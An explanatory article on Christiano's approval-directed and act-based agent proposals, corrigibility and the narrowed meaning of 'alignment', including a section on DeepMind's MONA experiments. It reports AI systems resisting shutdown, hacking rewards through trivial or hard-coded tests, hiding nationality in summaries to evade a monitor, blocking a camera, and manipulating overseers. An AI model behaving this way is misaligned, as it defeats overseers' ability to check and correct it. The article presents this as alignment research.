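# Paul Christiano's alignment proposals of 2016–2018 and the narrowing of "alignment" to intent alignment

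## The problem Christiano was writing about

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, loosely the attempt to build AI systems whose aims do not conflict with those of the people they serve. Between 2014 and 2018 he published, mostly on his own blog, several designs for AI systems that would follow a person's approval or preferences at each step, and a training scheme, iterated amplification, meant to keep such systems working on that person's behalf as they grew more capable. In April 2018 he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, where the operator is the person or group whose wishes the AI should serve. He acknowledged that other researchers had been using the word "alignment" more broadly. Both the designs and the definition respond to an older worry about machines that pursue goals.

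### Goal-directed agents

A goal-directed agent is an AI that chooses actions by how well their consequences serve a goal. In the usual formal version, the goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent takes the action a with the highest expected utility, E[U | a], which is the probability-weighted average of U over the outcomes that might follow a.

The worry is about agents of this kind whose goal is almost right. Soares (2017), then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, explained it in a talk at Google with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The apprentice sets an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and scores outcomes with a utility function U, which is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. Expected utility is then the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose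 that after one round of buckets this probability is 99.9 per cent. There might be a slow leak, or the broom might have misjudged the water level, so another round would raise it to 99.99 per cent. The gain is tiny, but nothing in U counts against another round, so the broom keeps pouring while the workshop floods. The apprentice also cares about dry floors and about nobody drowning, but he left these out of U, so they have no effect on what the broom does.

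Suppose next that the broom has a suspend button. Pressing it stops the broom and makes a full cauldron less likely, so actions that keep people away from the button score higher than actions that leave it within reach. The broom needs no survival instinct for this to be true. A weak agent with this goal spills some water. An agent that can out-plan the people around it has far more ways to protect the button. It also has reason to acquire money, computing power and influence, because they raise the probability of almost any outcome, including a full cauldron. The fear is therefore that a small error in the goal that would be harmless in a weak system could be disastrous in a powerful one.

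In *AI Alignment*, a 2016 MIRI talk that also used the cauldron, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave one reason to expect a capable AI to have a utility function: coherent decisions imply one. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. An agent that never wastes resources this way behaves as though it were maximizing some utility function. This result is weaker than it looks because it doesn't specify what the function is about. A perfectly coherent agent could care only about following instructions, for example. The broom is dangerous because its function concerns a state of the world that it can go on securing indefinitely.

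Christiano had often sided with those who expected AI to be goal-directed, and he still thought there were good reasons to expect it. But in December 2014 he wrote that the issue was not settled and that it might be possible to specify good actions directly, and his first proposal came out of that doubt.

### Reinforcement learning

Engineers usually train a modern AI rather than write its goal as a formula over states of the world. Christiano mainly had in mind reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The AI takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the AI so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Over many thousands of rounds, the AI can become very good at collecting reward.

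In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. No such number exists for governing well, enforcing the law or running a company, examples Christiano gave in a 2018 interview with the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, so developers use what they can measure. He said it is easy to train systems to maximize profits, to get users to visit a website, or to get them to press a button saying that the AI did well. Each of these is close to something people want, but not the same as it. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) named producing a reward function as the key challenge in making an aligned counterpart to "model-free" reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns which actions lead to reward without building an explicit model of its surroundings.

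An obvious remedy is to let a person supply the reward by judging what the AI does. This is a reasonable plan for weak systems, because the person can ask for something that looks good and check whether it does. It fails when the person can't follow the AI's reasons. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a particular design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The person in charge can approve the design and wait for the consequences, or refuse it. Always refusing would mean giving up a large share of what the AI could do. In much of his work in these years, Christiano looked for a third option, in which the person gets better at judging as the AI gets better at acting.

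Researchers at MIRI had identified the same difficulty. Taylor et al. (2016) surveyed eight research areas, and the first problem on their list was how to train reinforcement learners to take actions that intelligent overseers can meaningfully assess. They named two main obstacles: specifying the right objective, and avoiding harm when the objective does not quite match what the designers intended. The second is important here because solving it would allow for success with an imperfect objective.

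### The control problem and Friendly AI

Christiano first called this subject the "control problem", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. The control problem is how to keep a powerful AI from harming its makers' interests. Bostrom considered two broad kinds of solution. One is to limit what the AI can do, for instance by sealing it in a "box", a computer with no connection to the outside. The other is to shape what the AI wants so that it has no reason to do harm. A perfectly secure box would be progress on the control problem even if the AI inside still wanted to be rid of its makers. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) uses "alignment" only for the approach of avoiding any difference in preferences between the AI and its makers, which excludes boxes.

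MIRI had begun with a more ambitious aim. Then called the Singularity Institute, it set out to create what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are good for humanity from the beginning and remain so while the AI rewrites and improves itself. Yudkowsky thought it hopeless and presumptuous for programmers to define good goals by writing down a list of values, and in 2004 he suggested aiming instead for coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those idealized wishes agree.

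A man who reaches for box A because he believes it holds a diamond would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same correction to everybody, and extends it to moral opinions and hopes for the future. Its attraction is that today's mistakes about what is good need not become permanent. The difficulty is that somebody has to define "knew more" and "thought longer" precisely enough for a machine, and the definition itself becomes the goal. An error in it would repeat the failure in the cauldron example, but with consequences for all of humanity.

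Friendly AI and the control problem overlap, but solving one need not solve the other. If engineers built a very powerful AI that faithfully did what they asked, they would have solved their control problem. But if they were cruel, or well-meaning and badly mistaken about what is good, the outcome might still be bad, and the project would then have failed by the standard of Friendly AI. MIRI's own language had moved some way toward the more modest aim of control by the 2016 survey, in which Taylor et al. wrote of behavior "aligned with the interests of the operators".

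### Christiano's version of the problem

Christiano shared MIRI's basic worry but expected events to unfold differently. He told 80,000 Hours he thought it much more likely that the first developers of very capable AI would be working in a world already full of AI that was almost as good, whereas in the classic story one AI far ahead of everything else takes the world by surprise. These developers would have little leeway and could not be choosy about how they used their systems. In a later interview, with Daniel Filan in 2021, he guessed that it would take between one and five years to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labor obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month.

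Competition therefore explains much of the problem in his account. He said in the 2018 interview that competitive pressure was "in some sense" the only reason there was a problem, since people with secure property and no rivals could take things slowly. He then qualified this, saying that even without competition people would want nicer things next year, and the problem might be a third as large. Either way, an aligned AI that works much worse than an unaligned one does not help much, because the people who deploy the unaligned one will gain an advantage.

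In his 2017 slides, Christiano turned this into a research target: researchers would take whatever AI system works in practice, call it the benchmark, and look for an aligned analog that does the same job about as well. This is a separate problem for each kind of AI. If researchers can solve it, nearly everyone is content. If they cannot, there is an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, unaligned systems gain influence, and society faces a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close the researchers came. MIRI, by contrast, hoped for AI that would beat its unaligned rivals, and was willing to choose an unusual design to get the goals right. Christiano's target favors a property that researchers can add to ordinary AI without first settling what humanity ultimately values. Someone with this target would plausibly want a word for that property alone.

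He thought the stakes were high. Speaking to Filan, he compared misaligned systems to bad employees, but said the comparison was fair only if one imagined ten of them for every human, doing nearly all the important work and running most of the militaries. His default picture of failure was gradual: people understand less and less of what is happening, and their instructions somehow never lead to anything. He put the expected loss from alignment failures at 10 or 20 per cent of humanity's potential. Even so, he was more hopeful than his colleagues at MIRI. He told Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, that the evidence did not yet justify confident pessimism, because the fact that few people were worried then did not show that few would be worried when human-level AI was closer.

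### The blog and its dates

For most of the period, Christiano was a graduate student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. After finishing his doctorate in learning theory in 2017, he did alignment research at OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, and eventually ran the team working on aligning language models. He was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

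He published on Medium, a blogging site. On an index page last edited in February 2016, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he described the contents as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and credited a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. He later renamed the blog "AI Alignment", and the titles of individual posts changed too. The piece he had announced as "Prosaic AI control", for example, appears in his 2018 collection as "Prosaic AI alignment". He said he changed the terms because some people had expressed concern about the phrase "the control problem".

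The main texts, in order:

- 1 December 2014: "Approval-directed agents", on AI that takes the action its overseer would rate most highly.
- Probably late 2015: "Act-based agents", which groups that design with others that rely on a user's short-term preferences. The date is an inference from a neighboring post, Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction*, in which he looks back over "the last year" since the first proposal.
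- 23 February 2016: ALBA, an explicit proposal for training aligned AI and the forerunner of iterated amplification.
- 19 November 2016: Christiano (2016), in *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, on how the three terms differ.
- 2017: "Corrigibility", on AI that helps people to oversee and correct it.
- 7 April 2018: "Clarifying 'AI alignment'", with the definition.
- October 2018: "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts", the research paper on amplification, which Christiano and Amodei announced for OpenAI. (Dario Amodei later became head of the AI company Anthropic.) On 29 October came Christiano (2018), in *Iterated Amplification*, with the first of the older posts gathered into a sequence.

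Some of the ideas are older than 2016. Approval-direction dates from 2014, as does the plan to start with a weak AI and a human overseer and strengthen both together, which Christiano set out in a follow-up three weeks after the first post. From 2016 on, he added an explicit training procedure, then his definition of alignment, and finally, in the October 2018 paper, experiments with amplification.

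### The question about the word

Christiano wrote in April 2018 that his definition of alignment was "significantly narrower" than some others. It covers whether an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, but not whether the AI succeeds or whether what the operator wants is good. That last question was central to Friendly AI. The 2018 definition therefore raises the questions of whether it took the word "alignment" away from the larger project of giving AI the right values, and whether it matters if it did.

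The first half of that question is historical and depends on whether "alignment" ever had one settled meaning. The second half depends partly on who hears the word. AISafety.info's *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* explains alignment to newcomers as getting AI to pursue the right goals. A reader with that definition in mind who hears that a company has aligned its AI will suppose the company has settled which goals are right, when it may have shown only that the AI tries to do what its operator wants. But if researchers had to solve all of ethics before calling a system aligned, they would have trouble describing their progress until then, and Christiano wanted a term for the part of the problem he thought most urgent.

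## Approval-directed agents

In December 2014, Christiano described an AI that he called an approval-directed agent. It predicts how highly a particular person would rate each action open to it and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. It has no goal for the state of the world. The full post, *Approval directed agents*, is on Arbital, a website that collected explanations of alignment ideas.

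### The rule

Christiano called the AI Arthur and its overseer Hugh. Let R(a) be the rating Hugh would give action a if he considered it at length. Arthur takes the action

a* = argmax E[R(a)],

where "argmax" picks the action with the highest value, and the expectation E averages over whatever Arthur doesn't know about Hugh's verdict. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action with the highest expected utility, argmax E[U | a].

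Hugh need not rate anything in practice. R(a) is his answer to a hypothetical question, and Arthur acts on a prediction of that answer.

Under this rule, the broom from the sorcerer's apprentice would stop pouring, because the apprentice would give a low rating to fetching another bucket when the cauldron was full and the room was flooded. He would also give a low rating to guarding the suspend button, if he understood that the broom was doing this.

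The two rules are similar if Hugh rates each action by how good he expects its consequences to be. R(a) is then E_H[U | a], where the subscript H marks an expectation under Hugh's beliefs. Arthur maximizes E[E_H[U | a]], its forecast of Hugh's forecast. Arthur's own knowledge of the consequences therefore affects its choice only if Hugh would come to know the same things. In chess, a goal-directed Arthur would play the winning moves, but an approval-directed one plays those Hugh thinks will win.

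### The limit on ability

Christiano wrote that this design limits the quality of decisions to the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because Arthur does something only if it looks good to both of them. If Arthur sees a brilliant move that Hugh would dismiss even after long thought, Arthur doesn't play it.

Hugh might still want such an assistant. His ratings are hypothetical, so he can oversee many Arthurs while doing other things, and saving his time is often the only reason to automate a task. Christiano also suggested several ways to raise the limit. The hypothetical Hugh can think about a decision for far longer than would be practical, with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also get help from Arthur, or use one approval-directed system to oversee a stronger successor, an idea Christiano later developed into iterated amplification.

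Christiano's most unusual suggestion was to have Hugh rate very small decisions. Hugh could rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final move. If Arthur makes billions of such choices a second, each of which Hugh would endorse after careful thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. Christiano acknowledged that it might then make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he counted this as an advantage. It is an advantage for performance but a drawback for safety, because Hugh has endorsed each step without being able to judge where the steps lead.

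### Three claimed advantages

Christiano connected his proposal to what Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", describing what is good by describing how to tell what is good. Coherent extrapolated volition is a scheme of this kind. An overseer who evaluates outcomes directly must be intelligent enough, at least in principle, to judge the entire future of the universe. Christiano thought this was overkill for near-term AI, since an approval-directed agent needs a verdict only on its next action. He expected that simple agents and simple overseers could be strengthened in parallel until they reached the same result. This requires "only" that simple overseers approve of more powerful ones and recognize which changes are improvements.

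Someone also has to define "considered at length", which is a smaller version of the problem of defining "thought longer" in coherent extrapolated volition. Christiano saw that long reflection might change Hugh, for example by making him care less about the real world or convincing him that he was living in a simulation. He proposed asking instead what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Hugh's answer would then be much easier to predict and less likely to be strange, but he would do much less of the extra thinking that was supposed to raise the limit on Arthur's ability.

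He also argued that approval-direction avoids locking in early mistakes. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal might never correct it, and designers could also lock in a bad theory of decision-making or bad starting beliefs. An approval-directed agent does what Hugh would approve of in each new situation, and it will look for flaws in its own design if he wants it to. But this protection depends on Hugh's judgment. If he would approve of replacing the approval rule with a fixed goal, Arthur will make the change, and it may be too late if Hugh disapproves afterward.

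The last advantage is that the design "fails gracefully". Christiano expected that if Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would behave lackadaisically and people would soon notice the mistake, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem. This is plausible for careless ratings, but less convincing when Hugh's errors favor particular actions, because Arthur takes the highest-rated action available. The more actions Arthur can consider, the more likely it is to choose one that Hugh has badly overrated. Christiano raised this possibility himself and hoped to deal with it through the agent's internal workings. His wider claim that near misses are safe concerns the later class of act-based agents.

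### How Hugh should rate: the bridge

Even a well-informed, well-meaning Hugh can get bad results from a careless rating scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge or wait. It puts the chance of collapse at 1 per cent and believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other. If the bridge is safe, he rates crossing 1 and waiting 0. If it would collapse, he reverses the ratings. The expected rating is therefore 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so Arthur drives across.

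On this scale, plunging into a river is rated no worse than a short delay, because both are "not the best action". Christiano proposed two corrections and thought Hugh should probably make both. Hugh can rate actions by what Arthur knows, giving crossing a high rating only if Arthur has established that the bridge is safe. He can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be. The graded numbers below illustrate the second correction and are not Christiano's.

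| Scale | Action | Rating if the bridge is safe (99%) | Rating if it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| All or nothing | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Graded | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Graded | Wait | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

On the graded scale Arthur waits, as he would whenever the penalty for delay is less than 0.01, a hundredth of the penalty for the collapse. To set such ratings well, Hugh has to understand which possibilities Arthur is weighing and why. This is one reason Christiano wanted Arthur's thinking to remain comprehensible to Hugh.

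### Ways to define approval

A programmer would still have to tell the machine what R(a) means. Christiano considered what this would take with three kinds of AI technology.

An approval-directed agent is easiest to build with a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The programmer asks how Hugh, the overseer, would rate action a on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The program repeats this for every action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Replacing Hugh with a more capable overseer only requires rewording the question.

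A system at the other extreme can judge only perfectly precise statements, such as whether a given algorithm returns a given output. Such a system needs a mathematical definition of approval. Christiano had written some candidate definitions. He was "pretty hesitant" about them, but he found it promising that one could make any progress in such an extreme case.

Christiano was less comfortable with a system that learns only from examples. In this version, Hugh sometimes enters ratings for particular actions, and Arthur predicts the rating he would enter for a new one. Christiano contrasted this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximize its future reward and so has reason to manipulate whoever provides the reward. He argued that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh, because it takes the action it predicts Hugh will rate highly and does not plan to change his ratings.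 But he noted that what Hugh enters later depends on what Arthur does now, so Arthur's prediction depends on its expectations about its own behavior. The prediction could therefore be self-fulfilling. If Arthur expects to take an action that would win Hugh over, it predicts a high rating for that action and so takes it. Christiano thought the scheme might turn out fine with caution, but he would not have used it where the stakes were high.

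A later version, closer to working software, used episodic reinforcement learning, in which training treats each decision as a separate round with its own score. Usually the system carries out the action its learner proposes. With some small probability, it instead sends a description of the action to the overseer, who scores it between −1 and 1 with help from other AI systems that work in the same way. The learner is trained to choose the action that would score best if the overseer reviewed it. Because nobody knows in advance which actions will be reviewed, a few reviews can guide many decisions.

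Christiano emphasized that engineers could already write this code, which was rare among proposals meant to work for very capable AI. He also expected it to perform poorly in most domains. It is easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to make it explain to a person why a particular motor command was right. As the learners improved, they might also find unintended ways to win approval. He hoped a second AI could expose a deceptive explanation by rebutting it. It would be harder to recover from an attack on the overseer's computer that recorded a high score before anyone could object.

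### Goals inside the agent

Christiano said the most important question for follow-up research was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behavior reappearing inside it. Arthur has the demanding task of predicting Hugh's ratings. It might run a calculation to improve its predictions, and it would then be pursuing a goal.

Christiano's answer was to apply the approval rule to Arthur's internal decisions as well. Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. Christiano hoped this would also deal with overrated actions. An agent that simply maximizes Hugh's approval may search for and find an action that Hugh would approve of only because he misunderstands it. If the approval rule also governs the search, Arthur doesn't carry it out, because Hugh would not approve of looking for his mistakes.

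The rule can't govern every step a computer takes, because checking whether Hugh would approve of a step itself requires moving data around. Christiano replied that the same is true of goal-directed programs, whose lowest-level steps happen because a programmer put them there. In both cases, people choose simple procedures because they expect those procedures to produce the right behavior overall.

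It is harder to make a system approval-directed when nobody designed it part by part. Christiano considered a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and keeps the ones that behave well in tests. The selected agents might earn high approval in the tests and pursue something else afterwards, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably maximize it. He thought it unlikely that people would build a whole agent this way, though he expected them to use such searches for components. Much of modern machine learning comes close to the case he thought unlikely, since training adjusts an entire neural network according to its outputs. Overseers can approve of the network's outputs more easily than they can find and approve of the steps that lead to them.

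### A modern test: MONA

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method closely related to approval-direction, at Google DeepMind. In a blog post about the paper, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they drew on Christiano's proposals.

They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Their target was hacking that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a high reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this. At step i, it adjusts the AI to maximize

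r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)],

where s is the situation, a the action and r the reward. The sum runs over all later steps j, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. Anything that raises later rewards, such as tampering with the way they are measured, therefore makes the current action look better. MONA drops the sum and maximizes

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i),

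where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is approval, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The AI can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. The approval must come from a prediction. If the overseer waits to see what happens and rewards that, later rewards are back in the formula.

MONA resembles Christiano's episodic version more than his original rule, because it uses real scores in training and doesn't ask what Hugh would say after long reflection. Under MONA, an AI can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is, but it no longer gains by preparing a deception for a later step.

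The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on programming problems. The model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and then code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list with Python's built-in function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

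The scorer may account for part of this result. In an interview with co-author David Lindner, Filan (2025) pointed out that if the scorer rewarded only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and MONA would give the model no reason to write thorough ones. Lindner agreed that the scorer probably had some unstated bias toward thorough tests, and said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thought a mildly biased scorer was a fair stand-in for a person who can't fully judge a set of tests but would find ten copies of the same one odd. Both methods used the same scorer, so a difference in scorers can't explain the difference in their results. But MONA still needed a scorer that rated good work at least slightly higher than the first step of a hack.

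In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on its summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

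The model trained the ordinary way beat that ceiling and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4 with or without the switch.

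In a variation on this experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model, let that copy make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval score. The model trained with MONA soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again, because doing so steered the other copy toward the rewarded answer. Hindsight, which Christiano had listed among the resources that could strengthen Hugh, is therefore risky. An overseer who judges by results can unknowingly approve the first half of a hack.

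The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera could push in a second box and collect the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, while agents that optimized over more steps learned to block the camera. In a further test, training with MONA stopped the cheating in an agent that had always cheated at the start, which suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering how to cheat.

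### What MONA costs

MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, since it doesn't try to maximize the total. This disadvantage is greatest when the measure is a good one. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players before they recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Filan was less sure, noting that Lee took the move seriously when he saw it. He proposed training a Go program on the judgments of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass that player.

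An approval-directed agent can in principle surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score is the reward an expert could expect to collect after the action, and training works perfectly, MONA's agent does at least as well as the expert. At every step it picks the action the expert would judge best, which the expert may fail to do. Lindner made the same point from experience, saying that he can often recognize an excellent research proposal that he would never have come up with. Christiano's limit therefore depends on what Hugh can recognize as good, which may be well beyond what Hugh can do himself.

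MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit within one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each expected test and returned the expected answer, and the researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that approval can also bring back long-term manipulation. For example, an overseer who judges the opening of a book by imagining the finished work may picture a bestseller and reward the opening, without realizing that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepted that a perfectly optimized agent could exploit this, but thought training was unlikely to find such strategies. He and Filan agreed that the danger arises when an overseer can foresee that a plan will appear to succeed but can't foresee the bad means by which it will. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for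 current systems, for which they would prefer better monitoring.

In their grid experiment, the approval scores came from a policy already known to behave correctly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing them with scores from simple classifiers trained on examples to tell intended behavior from cheating. In DeepMind's published data, which he used for comparison, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA with exact approval led to no cheating and to the intended behavior in 99.9 per cent. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never cheated, but it did what he intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, and he points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. He trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most of his settings only once.

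## Act-based agents and corrigibility

Approval is only one way to tie an AI's next action to a person's wishes. Christiano came to see approval-direction as one of three designs with a common idea behind them:

- An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would rate most highly.
- An imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner works out what its user is trying to get done and takes the action the user would prefer.

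Suppose an AI has to answer a meeting invitation. An imitation learner predicts the reply its user would dictate. An approval-directed agent predicts how the user would rate various replies and sends the one with the highest predicted rating. A narrow value learner infers that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and looks for a reply that achieves this. All three rely on the user's short-term preferences about what the AI should do now, not on preferences about how the distant future should turn out. Christiano called them act-based agents, a name he credited to Yudkowsky.

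Christiano used chess to show that "short-term" is a matter of degree. A player choosing a move may think that castling looks best. She may also want to keep her bishop, to win the game, to have people respect her research team when they hear that she won, and to live a fulfilling life. Each preference bears on the same move, but each is broader than the one before. Preferences can also be narrower, such as those about the individual steps of thought that produce a move. He said he did not know which differences along this scale mattered, or how broad a preference could be before errors about it became dangerous.

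### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano contrasted narrow value learning with an ambitious version. An ambitious value learner tries to learn what a person wants over the very long term. If its user died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing her goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. For months or years it might do things its user would never have chosen, because it concluded that they served her real values better. A narrow value learner learns the smaller aims its user is already pursuing, such as fixing a particular software bug without introducing new ones. It may correct her mistakes, but only those she would recognize as mistakes.

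Christiano thought the ambitious version would be very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against others', and he doubted that there was always a single fact about what a person wants. An ambitious learner would also need answers about population ethics and about which creatures matter, and he did not see how to get them even with unlimited computing power.

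The narrow version is closer to ordinary engineering, but it may be too limited. A sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use them. Christiano gave three reasons to think narrow learning can achieve more than it seems to. First, some of people's short-term aims are very general, such as acquiring resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of their AI systems, and an AI could use its full abilities to pursue them. Second, an AI that understood the small aims behind a person's deliberation could correct errors in it without knowing what the person would conclude. Third, people working with such assistants might form and carry out sophisticated plans themselves.

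The first of these reasons uses "narrow" in a very broad sense. An AI that uses superhuman skill to gather resources for someone is doing much more than scheduling an appointment, but Christiano's distinction is about which preferences the AI serves, not the size of the task. Rohin Shah, later one of the DeepMind researchers behind MONA, used the phrase "narrow value learning" differently. His *What is narrow value learning?* defines it as producing wanted behavior in a limited domain, without expecting that behavior to carry over to new circumstances. Imitation learning counts as narrow value learning under Shah's definition, whereas Christiano treated the two as separate designs.

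### Why near misses might be safe

Christiano's main argument for act-based agents was that they tolerate errors. An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that its user would not approve of being killed, would not order it, and would not think it helped with anything she is trying to do. All three designs therefore avoid killing her, even if they are wrong about much else. Similarly, an AI with a roughly correct picture of its user will ask her what to do without trying to manipulate her answer, which gives her the chance to improve the picture. Christiano compared the right behavior to a point surrounded by a huge crater of behavior that is good enough, so designers only have to land somewhere in the crater.

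Yudkowsky objected that a machine might not learn the human-looking rule. It might instead infer that people tend to choose and approve of actions that maximize expected utility, and adopt that as its general theory of people. If it then got the meaning of "utility" slightly wrong, the theory could imply that the user would approve of something that kills her. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the dispute was about how hard it is for a machine to detect that. He thought a competent predictor would at least be uncertain, but acknowledged that the prediction might look absurd to people only because they are people predicting other people.

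Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, accepted the argument for an AI that samples from the range of things people actually do. Most actions close to acceptable human actions are also acceptable, but an AI that searches for the highest-scoring action will find extreme cases that nobody anticipated. He mentioned quantilizing as a safer alternative. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take and picks at random from the top fraction q of them, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. If a person would do something disastrous with probability p, the quantilizer does so with probability at most p/q, whereas a pure maximizer has no such limit. With p at one in a million and q at 1 per cent, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000.

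Carey's objection affects approval-directed agents and narrow value learners more than imitation learners. An imitation learner that reproduces human choices stays close to what people do. The other two may search far outside that range, so they need predictions of their users' wishes that stay accurate for the options the search finds.

In March 2026 Steve Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defended approval-direction in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, building on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. If an AI tries to maximize the evaluation a person will eventually give, brainwashing her is a good plan, because she will be delighted afterwards, but the plan scores low if the AI judges it by what she thinks of it now. Byrnes compared the second kind of AI to a man who admires somebody for valuing honesty. Tricking his hero into thinking him honest would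 win the man praise later, but he is put off by the thought of what the hero would say about the trick.

Byrnes did not claim to know how to build this. An AI considers far too many plans for a person to inspect, so it has to rely on a learned model of her judgment, which can be wrong. The objections of Yudkowsky and Carey therefore still apply. Judging plans by the person's current views removes the AI's incentive to change her mind, but the AI may still be mistaken about what those views are.

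### Whether goal-directed reasoning comes back

Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI could avoid goal-directed reasoning by predicting people. In a 2016 exchange, Christiano restated the argument as he understood it. People solve hard problems partly by choosing what to think about based on where it is likely to lead, so a machine that predicts an intelligent person must reproduce this way of choosing. If designers do not build it in deliberately, training will produce it anyway, in a part of the model that nobody understands. A design that "just" requires a good predictor of human choices could then go disastrously wrong in as many ways as any other powerful AI.

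Christiano thought this was mostly right but disagreed with MIRI about what researchers should do in response. MIRI wanted to find the correct theory of decision-making before anyone built a powerful agent, partly because many incorrect theories are stable, meaning that an agent that starts with one and judges by it will see no reason to replace it. Christiano replied that an act-based agent could start with a bad theory and end up with a good one, because it defers to people who can correct it. He called this a central advantage and said nobody had given a strong answer to it.

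The best answer Christiano could construct was that an agent with a bad theory might do something irreversible before anyone corrected it. Philosophers had already found some strange cases, such as blackmail by a superintelligence that does not yet exist, and there might be more. Christiano granted that this answer had some merit, but people could make the same mistakes without AI. He thought such puzzles were much less urgent unless decisions about AI committed humanity for the long term.

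Others worried about the act-based rule itself, and Rice collected several such doubts in *Possibility of act-based agents*. One concerns Christiano's hope that the approval rule would also restrain the agent's own search for highly rated actions. The agent must still choose actions somehow, and until someone specifies that method mathematically, it might turn out to be maximization again.

### From act-based to corrigible

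In *Corrigibility*, posted in June 2017, Christiano turned the robustness argument into a more general case for optimism. A 2015 MIRI paper by Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong had called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It should tolerate being switched off, not deceive its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and make sure any successor it builds behaves the same way. Christiano used the word in what he called the broadest possible sense, so that a corrigible AI also helps people work out whether they built the right AI, stay informed about its behavior, clarify their preferences, and acquire resources that remain under their control.

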